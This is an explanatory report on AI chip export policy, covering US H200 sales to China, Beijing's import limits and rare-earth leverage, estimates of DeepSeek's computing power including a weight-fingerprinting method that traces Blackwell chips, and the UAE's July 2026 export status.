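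The same day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures should Washington "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but the rule took effect that day. Five days later, China extended its suspension of a ban on selling several minerals to the United States instead of retaliating. Washington then announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and Beijing called for talks while reserving the right to respond.

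### What a shipment of H200s buys

The H20 was a much weaker chip than the H200 for some kinds of work and only slightly weaker for others. These are approximate figures from Nvidia's published specifications, with speeds for 16-bit arithmetic:

| Chip | Operations per second | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (made for China) | 0.15 × 10^15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB per second |
| H200 | 1 × 10^15 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second |
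| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2.3 × 10^15 | 192 GB | 8 TB per second |
| Rubin (leading generation in 2026) | 4 × 10^15 | 288 GB | 22 TB per second |

Training a model depends mostly on a chip's processing speed. Running one for users often depends more on memory speed, because the chip reads the model's weights repeatedly as it produces an answer. The H20 has more than four-fifths of the H200's memory speed but less than a sixth of its processing speed, so it was reasonable for running models but poor for training them. The H200 is good at both, though The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* places it two generations behind Rubin.

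How much training could the chips in Hong Kong do? In practice, a large cluster gets perhaps 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, because chips wait for data and for one another. At that rate, 600,000 H200s would perform

600,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2.4 × 10^20 operations a second.

A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would then take

(5 × 10^26) / (2.4 × 10^20) ≈ 2.1 million seconds, or about 24 days.

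A training run of that size would use 50 times the computation above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. It would take more than five months on 600,000 H20s.

This calculation gives an upper bound on what the chips could do in 16-bit arithmetic, though training in 8-bit arithmetic could be nearly twice as fast. It treats the chips as one cluster, but several companies would share them and use many to serve customers. At about 700 watts each, the chips would draw 420 megawatts, not counting cooling. The same run would take just over six months on the 75,000 chips approved for Alibaba, and almost four years for a company with 10,000.

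About 750 H200s bring a foreign data centre up to the November threshold, and together they could perform about 10^25 operations in a year. A Chinese developer relying on one data centre below the threshold would need about 50 years for the larger run.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been the best-known advocate of selling to China. "Shielding Chinese chip makers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," he said on an earnings call in 2025. He argues that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep depending on American technology, while a ban sends their orders to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which can use the money and experience to catch up. Kessler said in January that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

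There is good evidence that Chinese AI developers depend on Nvidia. Most Nvidia customers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and would have to adapt it to use another company's chips. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, told Reuters after the December announcement that training of leading Chinese models "still relies on Nvidia cards". There is also evidence that Chinese chipmakers are speeding up. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the date for its next AI chip by nine months, to early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

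Huawei made that announcement when H200 sales had been legal for months, so American export restrictions can't be the whole reason for its progress. Beijing's import limits also kept customers for Huawei. Those limits seriously weaken the argument from dependence, because Chinese companies can't become dependent on chips that their government won't let them import, even if the US licenses the sales.

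The strength of the revenue argument depends on the year. Huang put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and complained that it was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". If Nvidia could win most of that market, China would matter a great deal to it. But in its best quarter, Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion under the licences, out of total revenue of $115.8 billion. Even if the 25 per cent charge applied to all of those sales, the US government would have received only about $600 million.

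### The case for denial

Supporters of denying China chips think the United States should not relieve China's shortage of computing power, because this holds back Chinese AI more than anything else. Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, said the November rule was "a pretty big shift" with "at least half-hearted enforcement".

China's reliance on rented chips supports this view, and the Institute for Progress attributes a further 22 per cent of the country's AI computing power to smuggled chips. If both estimates are right, nearly half of that power came from sources that Washington is now trying to cut off. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reports. The delay at Zhipu would be stronger evidence if it lasted, since developers miss release dates for many reasons.

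Denying Chinese developers Nvidia chips does not stop them from training models, because they can make up for the lower performance of Huawei chips by using more of them. Stephen Wu, an investor, told AFP that this takes more electricity and money, which the developers can afford because Chinese power is cheap and the state subsidises the chips. On this account, denial mainly raises the cost of training, by an amount that depends on how many chips Huawei can produce. A developer that cannot get enough of them will have to wait.

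More than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of firms it considers linked to China's armed forces. Former US official Chris McGuire called this "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). He doubted that the Commerce Department had done any serious national security review. The department replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements.

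The figure is somewhat less damning than it sounds. Tencent was already on the list, but Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD were formally added only in June 2026, after BIS had approved their licences. Tencent runs WeChat and Alibaba runs online shops, so either could use H200s for non-military work. Still, a licence for a company's data centre gives the United States little control over how the data centre is later used.

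Supporters and opponents of selling H200s to China agree that the chips would help Chinese developers now, but disagree about how much Huawei would lose if those developers bought American chips, and how soon the United States would benefit. The case for selling holds only if Huawei's loss outweighs what the chips add to Chinese AI in the meantime. Neither the harm nor the benefit can be very large while Beijing keeps most of the chips out.

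### Why Beijing refused chips its companies wanted

A Chinese developer choosing a chip compares the H200 with the other chips it can get this year. The Chinese government also has reason to consider how dependent all Chinese developers will be on U.S. chips next year, because that determines what Washington can demand of them.

Suppose American chips are worth 10 a year to Chinese developers and, after the price, buying them this year leaves the developers 2 better off than buying Chinese chips. If they buy American, Huawei loses orders and its chips are worth only 5 next year. Washington could then demand up to 10 − 5 = 5 for continued supply, in money or political concessions. If they buy from Huawei, its chips are worth 8 next year and Washington can demand at most 2. Refusing American chips therefore leaves China 2 worse off this year and up to 3 better off next year, so a government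 that values a gain next year at more than two-thirds of the same gain this year should refuse.

The developers would still prefer to buy, because one company's order hardly changes Huawei's progress and most of the later benefit goes to other companies. The numbers are invented, but the gap between what suits one buyer and what suits the country doesn't depend on them. That gap also explains why Beijing had to issue guidance instead of leaving the decision to the market.

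American policy had given Beijing further reason to worry about future supply. Washington stopped H20 exports and allowed them again within three months, so a Chinese company could hardly count on steady deliveries of the H200. Chinese officials also reportedly feared that chips passing through the United States might acquire hidden vulnerabilities. China's internet regulator questioned whether Nvidia's optional software for verifying a chip's location could serve as a backdoor. Nvidia says it cannot spy on users with this software or switch chips off remotely.

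The refusal was only partial. In December 2025 Chinese officials were considering requiring companies to buy a certain proportion of domestic chips with their H200s, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Croatian site tportal in *Nvidia do sredine veljače namjerava započeti s isporukama H200 čipova Kini*. Letting several companies have about 10,000 chips each fits this approach, since it gives leading developers some help and leaves most of the market to Huawei.

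Renting chips abroad also made it easier for Beijing to refuse H200s, because companies that could not import them could still use newer Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The November rule made this alternative much worse, so the chips in Hong Kong should be worth more to Beijing now than they were in October. If Beijing now admits them, that would support this explanation. If it still keeps them out when its developers have fewer alternatives, it must value independence very highly or be very suspicious of the chips.

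### Rare earths and American leverage

China, in turn, supplies critical minerals to the United States. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in what many saw as retaliation for American limits on chip technology. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, it restricted exports of seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. It broadened those restrictions in October, before the two presidents reached a truce in South Korea. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) gives this sequence.

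*China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, 2026) credits China's export controls with helping to make Washington back down in the trade war. Trump approved sales of the H200 little more than a month after the truce. The approval may have been part of what Washington conceded in return, but the timing is weak evidence of that. Huang had already lobbied for the sales for months, and some American officials had concluded that a total ban was helping Chinese chipmakers.

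The minerals did not prevent the November rule either. Washington issued it days before a summit, with the truce due to expire in January, and China responded with a threat. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing attributed the latest curbs to divisions within the American government and so had an incentive to protect its relationship with Trump. In her view, restoring the rare-earth controls would have destroyed the truce just when China most needed to prevent further export controls. Carrying out the threat would also give American buyers more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, weakening China's position later.

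China can still threaten to restrict mineral exports. It extended its pause on the rare-earth controls only until 10 January 2027 and its pause on the minerals ban until 27 January. Foreign data centres with Chinese customers have until 17 February to get their licences, so Beijing can restore both restrictions before that deadline. It has never suspended its ban on supplying American military users.

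China's threat to withhold minerals would probably do damage sooner than the American threat to withhold chips. A factory that runs out of gallium has to stop, while a developer that gets no new chips can keep using its old ones, though it falls further behind with each generation. China's leverage is therefore most useful in a short confrontation, and American leverage in a long one. That gives the United States a reason to avoid a sudden break while it looks for other sources of minerals, and gives China a reason to stall while Huawei improves its chips.

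### Where Nvidia and Washington disagree

Nvidia gains from a sale to China if it earns more than it could by using the same factory capacity for another customer. It also gains later if Chinese programmers keep writing software for CUDA. The US government has to consider how much the sale strengthens a rival, a harm that Nvidia does not directly bear. The company therefore wanted to sell more advanced chips than the government would allow. It asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China but never got it, and it had to accept a volume cap and a 25 per cent charge to sell the H200 there.

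The American government was also divided. The Commerce Department defended the H200 sales, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the November rule. Trump then helped Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive after a brief absence, a week after the Commerce Department had tightened the controls that Huang opposed. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably hope for better terms from one part of the government than from another.

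By November Nvidia had less to lose from the controls than its lobbying suggested. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut its data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, or 10 to 14 per cent of revenue at the latest quarter's rate. Kress replied that the rule would not reduce total revenue, because so many customers were waiting for newer chips. If she is right, Nvidia can give up Chinese customers for now without losing revenue overall, but it may still lose them to Huawei for good, as Huang fears. On 30 November the company said it would apply the new rules on remote access worldwide and require some foreign data centres to use a tool that verifies where its chips are.

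Much of the immediate cost falls on data-centre operators in Southeast Asia. Companies have invested more than $30 billion in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, and many built for Chinese customers and may have to cut prices to attract others. American developers, who struggle to build enough data centres at home, could rent the chips that Chinese developers have to give up. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70 per cent of its clients by mid-2027.

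## Estimating DeepSeek's computing power from outside

How much a shipment of chips strengthens a recipient depends on what the recipient already has, which a rival can often only estimate. Public figures for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose parent company is the hedge fund High-Flyer, range from about 2,000 to 50,000 chips, partly because they measure different things.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V3

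In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. DeepSeek reported that training had taken 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed to comply with export limits. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate Gregory Allen used in testimony to Congress, the training would have cost about $5.6 million. DeepSeek described a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would have needed about 57 days to complete it.

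That figure is the price of renting chips for one training run. It excludes salaries and, according to DeepSeek, earlier research and experiments. Buying 2,048 chips at, say, $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. High-Flyer also owned far more chips than the run needed. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Financial Times report that the fund had acquired over 10,000 A100s, then Nvidia's best chip, by mid-2022.

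Many commentators took V3 as proof that export controls had failed and that a strong model no longer needed many advanced chips. Allen sees some merit in the first claim but rejects the second. Others doubted DeepSeek's account. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not discuss them because of export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but it counted a mix of Hopper chips, some of which DeepSeek could have bought legally.

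The V3 figures can't settle this dispute, because an exact figure for one run doesn't put an upper limit on how many chips a company owns. With 50,000 chips, DeepSeek could have finished the same run in under three days, using the same number of chip-hours.

Most developers disclose even less. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* covers the 4,000 models most downloaded from its platform in May 2026 and finds that developers seldom say what hardware they used.

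### Following the chips

Customs records might reveal chips that a company doesn't disclose, but the trade category for AI servers also includes laptops. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted only records that named restricted Nvidia chips. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 chips in about six months. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

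The research institute Epoch AI worked from overall trade flows instead. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia alone, over 200 times the C4ADS figure. C4ADS's method misses any shipment with a false label, while Epoch AI's can mistake lawful trade for smuggling. Seizures are little help in estimating the total. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, Malaysian customs linked one network to at least five seizure cases worth over $25 million, less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's figure.

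Prosecutions cover fewer chips in more detail. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the public allegations to the end of 2025 and gets about 157,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to 282,000 H100s. Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, but state explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them, and the remaining 50,000 or so may not all be in China.

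Nobody knows how much smuggling escapes detection. Epoch AI estimates in its main text that 10 to 80 per cent is detected, though a note gives 10 to 60. If every allegation were true, the total smuggled would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents at 80 per cent detection and 2.8 million at 10 per cent.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, estimated the Chinese black market by multiplying the number of sellers by what each sells. Epoch AI adapted the method. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low figures gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million. Simulations that draw many values from such ranges produce narrower but still wide results:

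| Estimate | Central figure | 90% range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000–800,000 | 40 |
| ChinaTalk, H100-equivalents through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 7 |
| Epoch AI from diverted chips, H100-equivalents through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million | 9 |
| Epoch AI from resale in China, same unit and period | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million | 10 |
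| Epoch AI combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 6 |

The estimates agree more closely than independent estimates should. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI partly did too. Both of Epoch AI's estimates also probably include some of the same chips, so combining the two estimates may have narrowed the range too much.

Epoch AI's central estimate implies that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power. The Institute for Progress puts the share at 22 per cent of a total that includes chips rented abroad. Epoch AI leaves those rentals out, and without them the Institute's figure rises to 29 per cent. Neither estimate shows how many smuggled chips went to DeepSeek.

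### Looking for chips in use

Satellite images can show a data centre's cooling equipment and power connection, which give a rough idea of how much electricity it can use. Servers with 50,000 H100s would draw around 64 megawatts before cooling, so a cluster of that size would be hard to hide in one place, but about 2,000 Blackwells would draw around 4 megawatts and could go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. The images also don't show who uses the chips or which generation they are. An analyst who mistook A100s for B200s would overestimate the computing power by a factor of about three.

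Any estimate based on chips inside China misses those that Chinese developers rent abroad. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and bring the models home. A developer could train a large model this way without owning any chips. The cloud company would know how many chips its customer had used, but an outsider could only place the number somewhere between zero and the data centre's total. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres should give American officials better records.

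Epoch AI guesses from 1,604 job postings that Chinese AI companies often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the main training of large models. The postings don't show how many domestic or foreign chips a company has, so they are only a limited guide to DeepSeek's computing power.

### Traces of Blackwell in published weights

In December 2025 the news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), smugglers had installed the chips in countries that allowed their sale, waited for them to pass inspection, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that a senior American official made a similar accusation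 in February 2026, said the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips. Nvidia has called reports of smuggling "far-fetched", but neither Nvidia, the official nor The Information gave evidence that the public could check.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published technical evidence on 12 November 2026. His method relies on the random-looking numbers that software puts into a model before training. The usual software, PyTorch, produces them on Nvidia chips with Philox, a generator that always gives the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed.

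The chip divides this work among parallel workers, whose number depends on how many processing units the chip has. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, relays DePue's simplified example. With 48 workers, one worker's numbers land at positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers, the same numbers land at positions 1, 41 and 81. Anyone who knows the sequence can therefore work out the number of workers from where the numbers ended up. Hopper chips have 132 processing units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

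Training changes most of these numbers but leaves some unchanged, such as the weights for symbols that never occurred in the training data. DePue tried about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, then tested the best ones on weights he had kept out of the search. He calculated that, with so many attempts, luck alone could produce a match about 8 standard deviations above random variation. His weakest result for the six Blackwell models was 49 standard deviations.

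| Model | Developer | Matching Nvidia chips | Test on a physical chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Hopper | H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | B300 reproduced 445 of 469 rows exactly |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | GB200 reproduced all 13 rows |
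| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | None reported |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |

For V4-Flash, 16 of the remaining 24 rows matched closely, and training had partly altered the other 8, according to a Russian account, *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). The H100 did not reproduce V4-Flash's rows, the B300 did not reproduce V3's, and changing the seed by one broke the matches. DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The results matched the disclosed hardware every time, Mahadik reports in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*.

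DePue found one other chip that could leave the same pattern. AMD's MI300X reproduced the Blackwell layouts when he switched on only 148 or 152 of its 304 units. He could test whether V4-Flash had used AMD chips because they sometimes round a calculation differently from Nvidia's. Of 377 surviving values on which the two makers' chips disagreed, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He couldn't rule out AMD for the other five models, but a developer would have had to run a whole cluster with about half of each chip's units switched off, for no clear reason. AMD's chips need an American export licence for China too.

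There is now strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells. The method can't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. It identifies only the hardware on which a developer set up the model, so the training could have run on other chips, though it is hard to see why a developer would set up a model on Blackwells and then train it on something slower. Kimi K3.1-Pro started from K3's weights and may have inherited K3's pattern.

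DePue's estimates of how many chips the developers used are much weaker. He suggests that V4-Flash took 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells six to eight weeks to train, assuming that Blackwells did the training and ran at 35 per cent of their rated speed. His wider range is 250 to 4,500 chips. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers said they were not confident in their chip counts.

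Independent checking has also been limited. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified the results, but he doesn't name them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* cites a 14 November analysis, which found that the public code lacked data for V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

The study does little to settle the argument over V3. V3's pattern fits DeepSeek's account, but it would also fit Wang's, because H800s, H100s and H200s all leave the same pattern. No later evidence has confirmed or refuted the figure of 50,000. The Information's report of about 2,000 Blackwells now looks more credible, although that many would be only about as fast as 4,600 H100s.

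### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose a rival, B, doesn't know whether A has received supply, and thinks there is a probability q that it hasn't. A would win a fight with probability 0.4 without supply and 0.6 with it. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, so A would accept any share of at least 0.3 without supply and at least 0.5 with it.

If B offers 0.5, A accepts in either case and B keeps 0.5. If B offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when A has no supply. A supplied A refuses and fights, which leaves B with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. On average the low offer gives B

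0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is more than 0.5 when q is above 0.5.

B therefore offers 0.3 if it puts q at 0.75. If A does have supply, the two sides fight, and B ends up with 0.3 when it could have kept 0.5. Had B known about the supply, it would have offered 0.5 and avoided the fight. If B instead puts q at 0.25 and A has no supply, A accepts and there is no fight, but B gives away 0.2 more than it needed to.

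In general, the low offer pays when

q > 2c / (p' − p + 2c),

where c is each side's cost of fighting, p is A's chance of winning without supply and p' its chance with supply. If supply could raise A's chance to 0.8, the threshold would fall from one half to one third. B would gamble more readily because satisfying a supplied A would cost it more. Spaniel's peaceful result works the other way, since weapons that narrow the gap between a weak and a strong recipient make the gamble less attractive.

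Better evidence prevents the fight only if it lowers q below the threshold. Suppose q starts at 0.75 and B then sees evidence that is twice as likely if A has supply. q falls to 0.6, and B still makes the low offer. If the evidence is nine times as likely, q falls to 0.25 and B offers 0.5. A smuggling survey whose estimates span a sixfold range may well be the weaker kind of evidence. DePue's matches could be the stronger kind, but only on whether a developer used Blackwells. They don't show how much the chips would help China in a conflict.

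### When to hide supply and when to advertise it

In the example, if A has been supplied, it gets 0.5 whether it fights or accepts the higher offer, so it gains nothing from secrecy. If the two sides would instead split the bargaining range equally, A would get 0.6 if its supply were known, so it should reveal it. If A has not been supplied, it gains from its rival's doubt, because a worried rival may offer it 0.5 instead of 0.3. Claims about hidden chips are therefore weak evidence, since a recipient without any would make them too, and releasing a strong model is more convincing.

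A developer has more reason to hide its supply of computing power if disclosure would end it. One that admitted using smuggled chips would help investigators find the smugglers, and one that named its data centre in Thailand might soon lose access to it. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using GB300s in Thailand and of acquiring servers that contained them. Bas and Coe's model suggests that secrecy also protects a recipient that has ordered chips but can't use them yet.

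A developer can also hide how many chips it used, because a strong model is more impressive if it took few. So outsiders have reason to be careful with DeepSeek's figures, but other companies have interests too. American competitors would rather believe that DeepSeek succeeded through secret chips than through better engineering, and Nvidia has sales to protect when it plays down smuggling.

A developer can publish a model's weights to show what the model can do while concealing the hardware behind it. DePue's method makes that harder, but a developer that knows about the method could overwrite the surviving numbers before release. DePue found no recognisable pattern in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have removed the pattern or set up the model differently.

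### Test scores and chip counts

A bank can learn more about whether an AI model could break into its network by testing the model than by counting its developer's chips. The British and American institutes that got Kimi K3 to step 17 of a simulated attack did not need to know what it was trained on. In September 2025 the American institute also tested three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks and found that they trailed the best American models on almost every one. But a model can score too high if its training data included the questions, and too low if the testers don't know how to get its best performance.

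Test scores are poor evidence of how many chips a developer has. The same score could come from a huge training run, a smaller one with better methods, or distillation of somebody else's model. Scores also don't show how many people can use the model at once. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes how Moonshot's Kimi K2 topped the rankings in July 2025 but ran very slowly, as the company acknowledged a few days after the launch. Tom's Hardware reports that a year later Moonshot ran short of computing power for Kimi K3 and put subscribers on a waiting list.

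Moonshot recommends at least 64 H20s to run K3, so 6,400 H20s could run at most 100 copies with that minimum setup. An armed force might need only one copy to plan an operation, but it would need many to search millions of intercepted messages quickly. For that search, the number of chips could matter more than a few points on a benchmark. The developer's chips may still be the wrong ones to count, because anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model.

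Chip counts are also a better guide than its models' scores to what a developer could train next, especially if a supplier may cut off its access to chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. A Chinese developer that trained its latest model on rented Nvidia Blackwell chips could therefore struggle to train a larger one without them.

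## American chips for the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) can openly buy the Nvidia Blackwell chips that Chinese developers have rented abroad or allegedly smuggled. It can't make such chips, but it has cheap energy, large investment funds and a location that matters to the US military. Washington was restricting its chip purchases in 2024, but by 2026 treated it as a favoured buyer.

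### From diversion risk to partner

Until July 2026, American export rules placed the UAE in two groups of countries that raise concerns about weapons: D:3, for chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, for missiles. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) points out that this was an odd place for a close security partner. American officials feared diversion, in which a buyer passes goods on to someone who could not have bought them directly. In April 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security blacklisted 11 entities, two of them in the UAE. One of its reasons was the shipment of controlled goods through the UAE to Iran, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports to 11 More Entities Restricted*.

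With AI chips, the bigger worry was China. G42, the UAE's main AI company, is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The company used Huawei equipment and owned a stake in ByteDance, but gave up both in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. In April of that year Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, which also gave Microsoft a seat on the board. Giving up its most obvious alternative to American suppliers made G42 a safer customer in American eyes, but it also meant G42 could no longer easily threaten to buy elsewhere.

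When Donald Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and help pay for American data centres in exchange for Nvidia chips and other technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The two countries also announced a 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi, with room for data centres drawing up to 5 gigawatts. Its first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle will operate.

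Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026* describes a preliminary deal under which the UAE could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies the rest. The limits the Biden administration announced in January 2025 would have allowed the UAE only a quarter to a third as much computing power.

The first licence was much smaller. In November 2025 the US government let G42 buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 Blackwell chips and gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance (US Commerce Department, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, 2025). In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that a first batch of chips had arrived (Khaleej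 Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026).

### The rule of 10 July 2026

In July BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes the closest US partners on export controls. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), grants less than the change of group suggests.

A:5 gives access to a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which lets approved buyers get certain military goods, satellites and equipment with both civilian and military uses without a licence for each purchase. The rule widens access to exceptions that carry their own conditions, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains, although press reports called such goods licence-free. Leaving D:4 also freed the UAE from extra restrictions on goods for missiles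 and drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres.

For AI chips, the change of group alone would have gone further than BIS wanted. D:4 was one of the groups for which BIS enforced its licence requirement, so once the UAE left it, most buyers there would have needed no licence. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE specifically and exempted only a list of approved buyers:

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization | Approval ends |
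|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | No date set |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | No date set |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment fund | Licence, with a promise of favourable review | No | Not applicable |
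| Other companies | Licence, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them | Not applicable |

The exemption for government agencies doesn't cover state-owned companies or contractors, and approved buyers still face controls on particular uses and users. American companies can keep importing chips into the UAE indefinitely, but the Emirati companies' permission lasts 270 days.

Under the rule's introduction, G42 and Core42 will also have to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The term isn't defined, so incorporating in an American state might be enough, or the companies might need an American parent or majority owner. The condition doesn't appear in the list of approved buyers. Under a note in that list, their approval ends automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so G42 might need BIS to act to keep its approval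 even if it had become fully American.

Export-control experts told the business news service EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause. EnterpriseAM suggests that Washington may want an easy way out if technology leaks to China, something to trade in later negotiations, or a stake in the company, like the one it took in Intel. G42 has reportedly discussed selling a majority stake to American companies but has not announced a deal. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi would more likely try to keep the status than restructure the company for it.

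### What each side gave

The rule cites the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says the UAE launched dozens of airstrikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Emirati officials then lobbied the White House for better export status. They pointed out that India had received that status after becoming a Major Defense Partner of the United States, a title the UAE had held since 2024.

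It is unclear how much of this help the UAE gave because of the chips. It had lobbied against the war and joined only after Iranian drones hit its own territory, so it had good reason to fight anyway. The rule looks more like a reward for past help and an incentive to continue than part of an agreed exchange.

The UAE also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade, or about $140 billion a year, which is roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output. The ambassador says the UAE has already invested a trillion dollars there, and MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But the pledge is only partly a concession, because Emirati funds would have made some of these investments anyway, for profit.

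In a separate deal four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Trump's financial disclosures report $263 million in income from the sale. Democrats in Congress say the deal creates a major conflict of interest, and one of them, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, suggested it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme.

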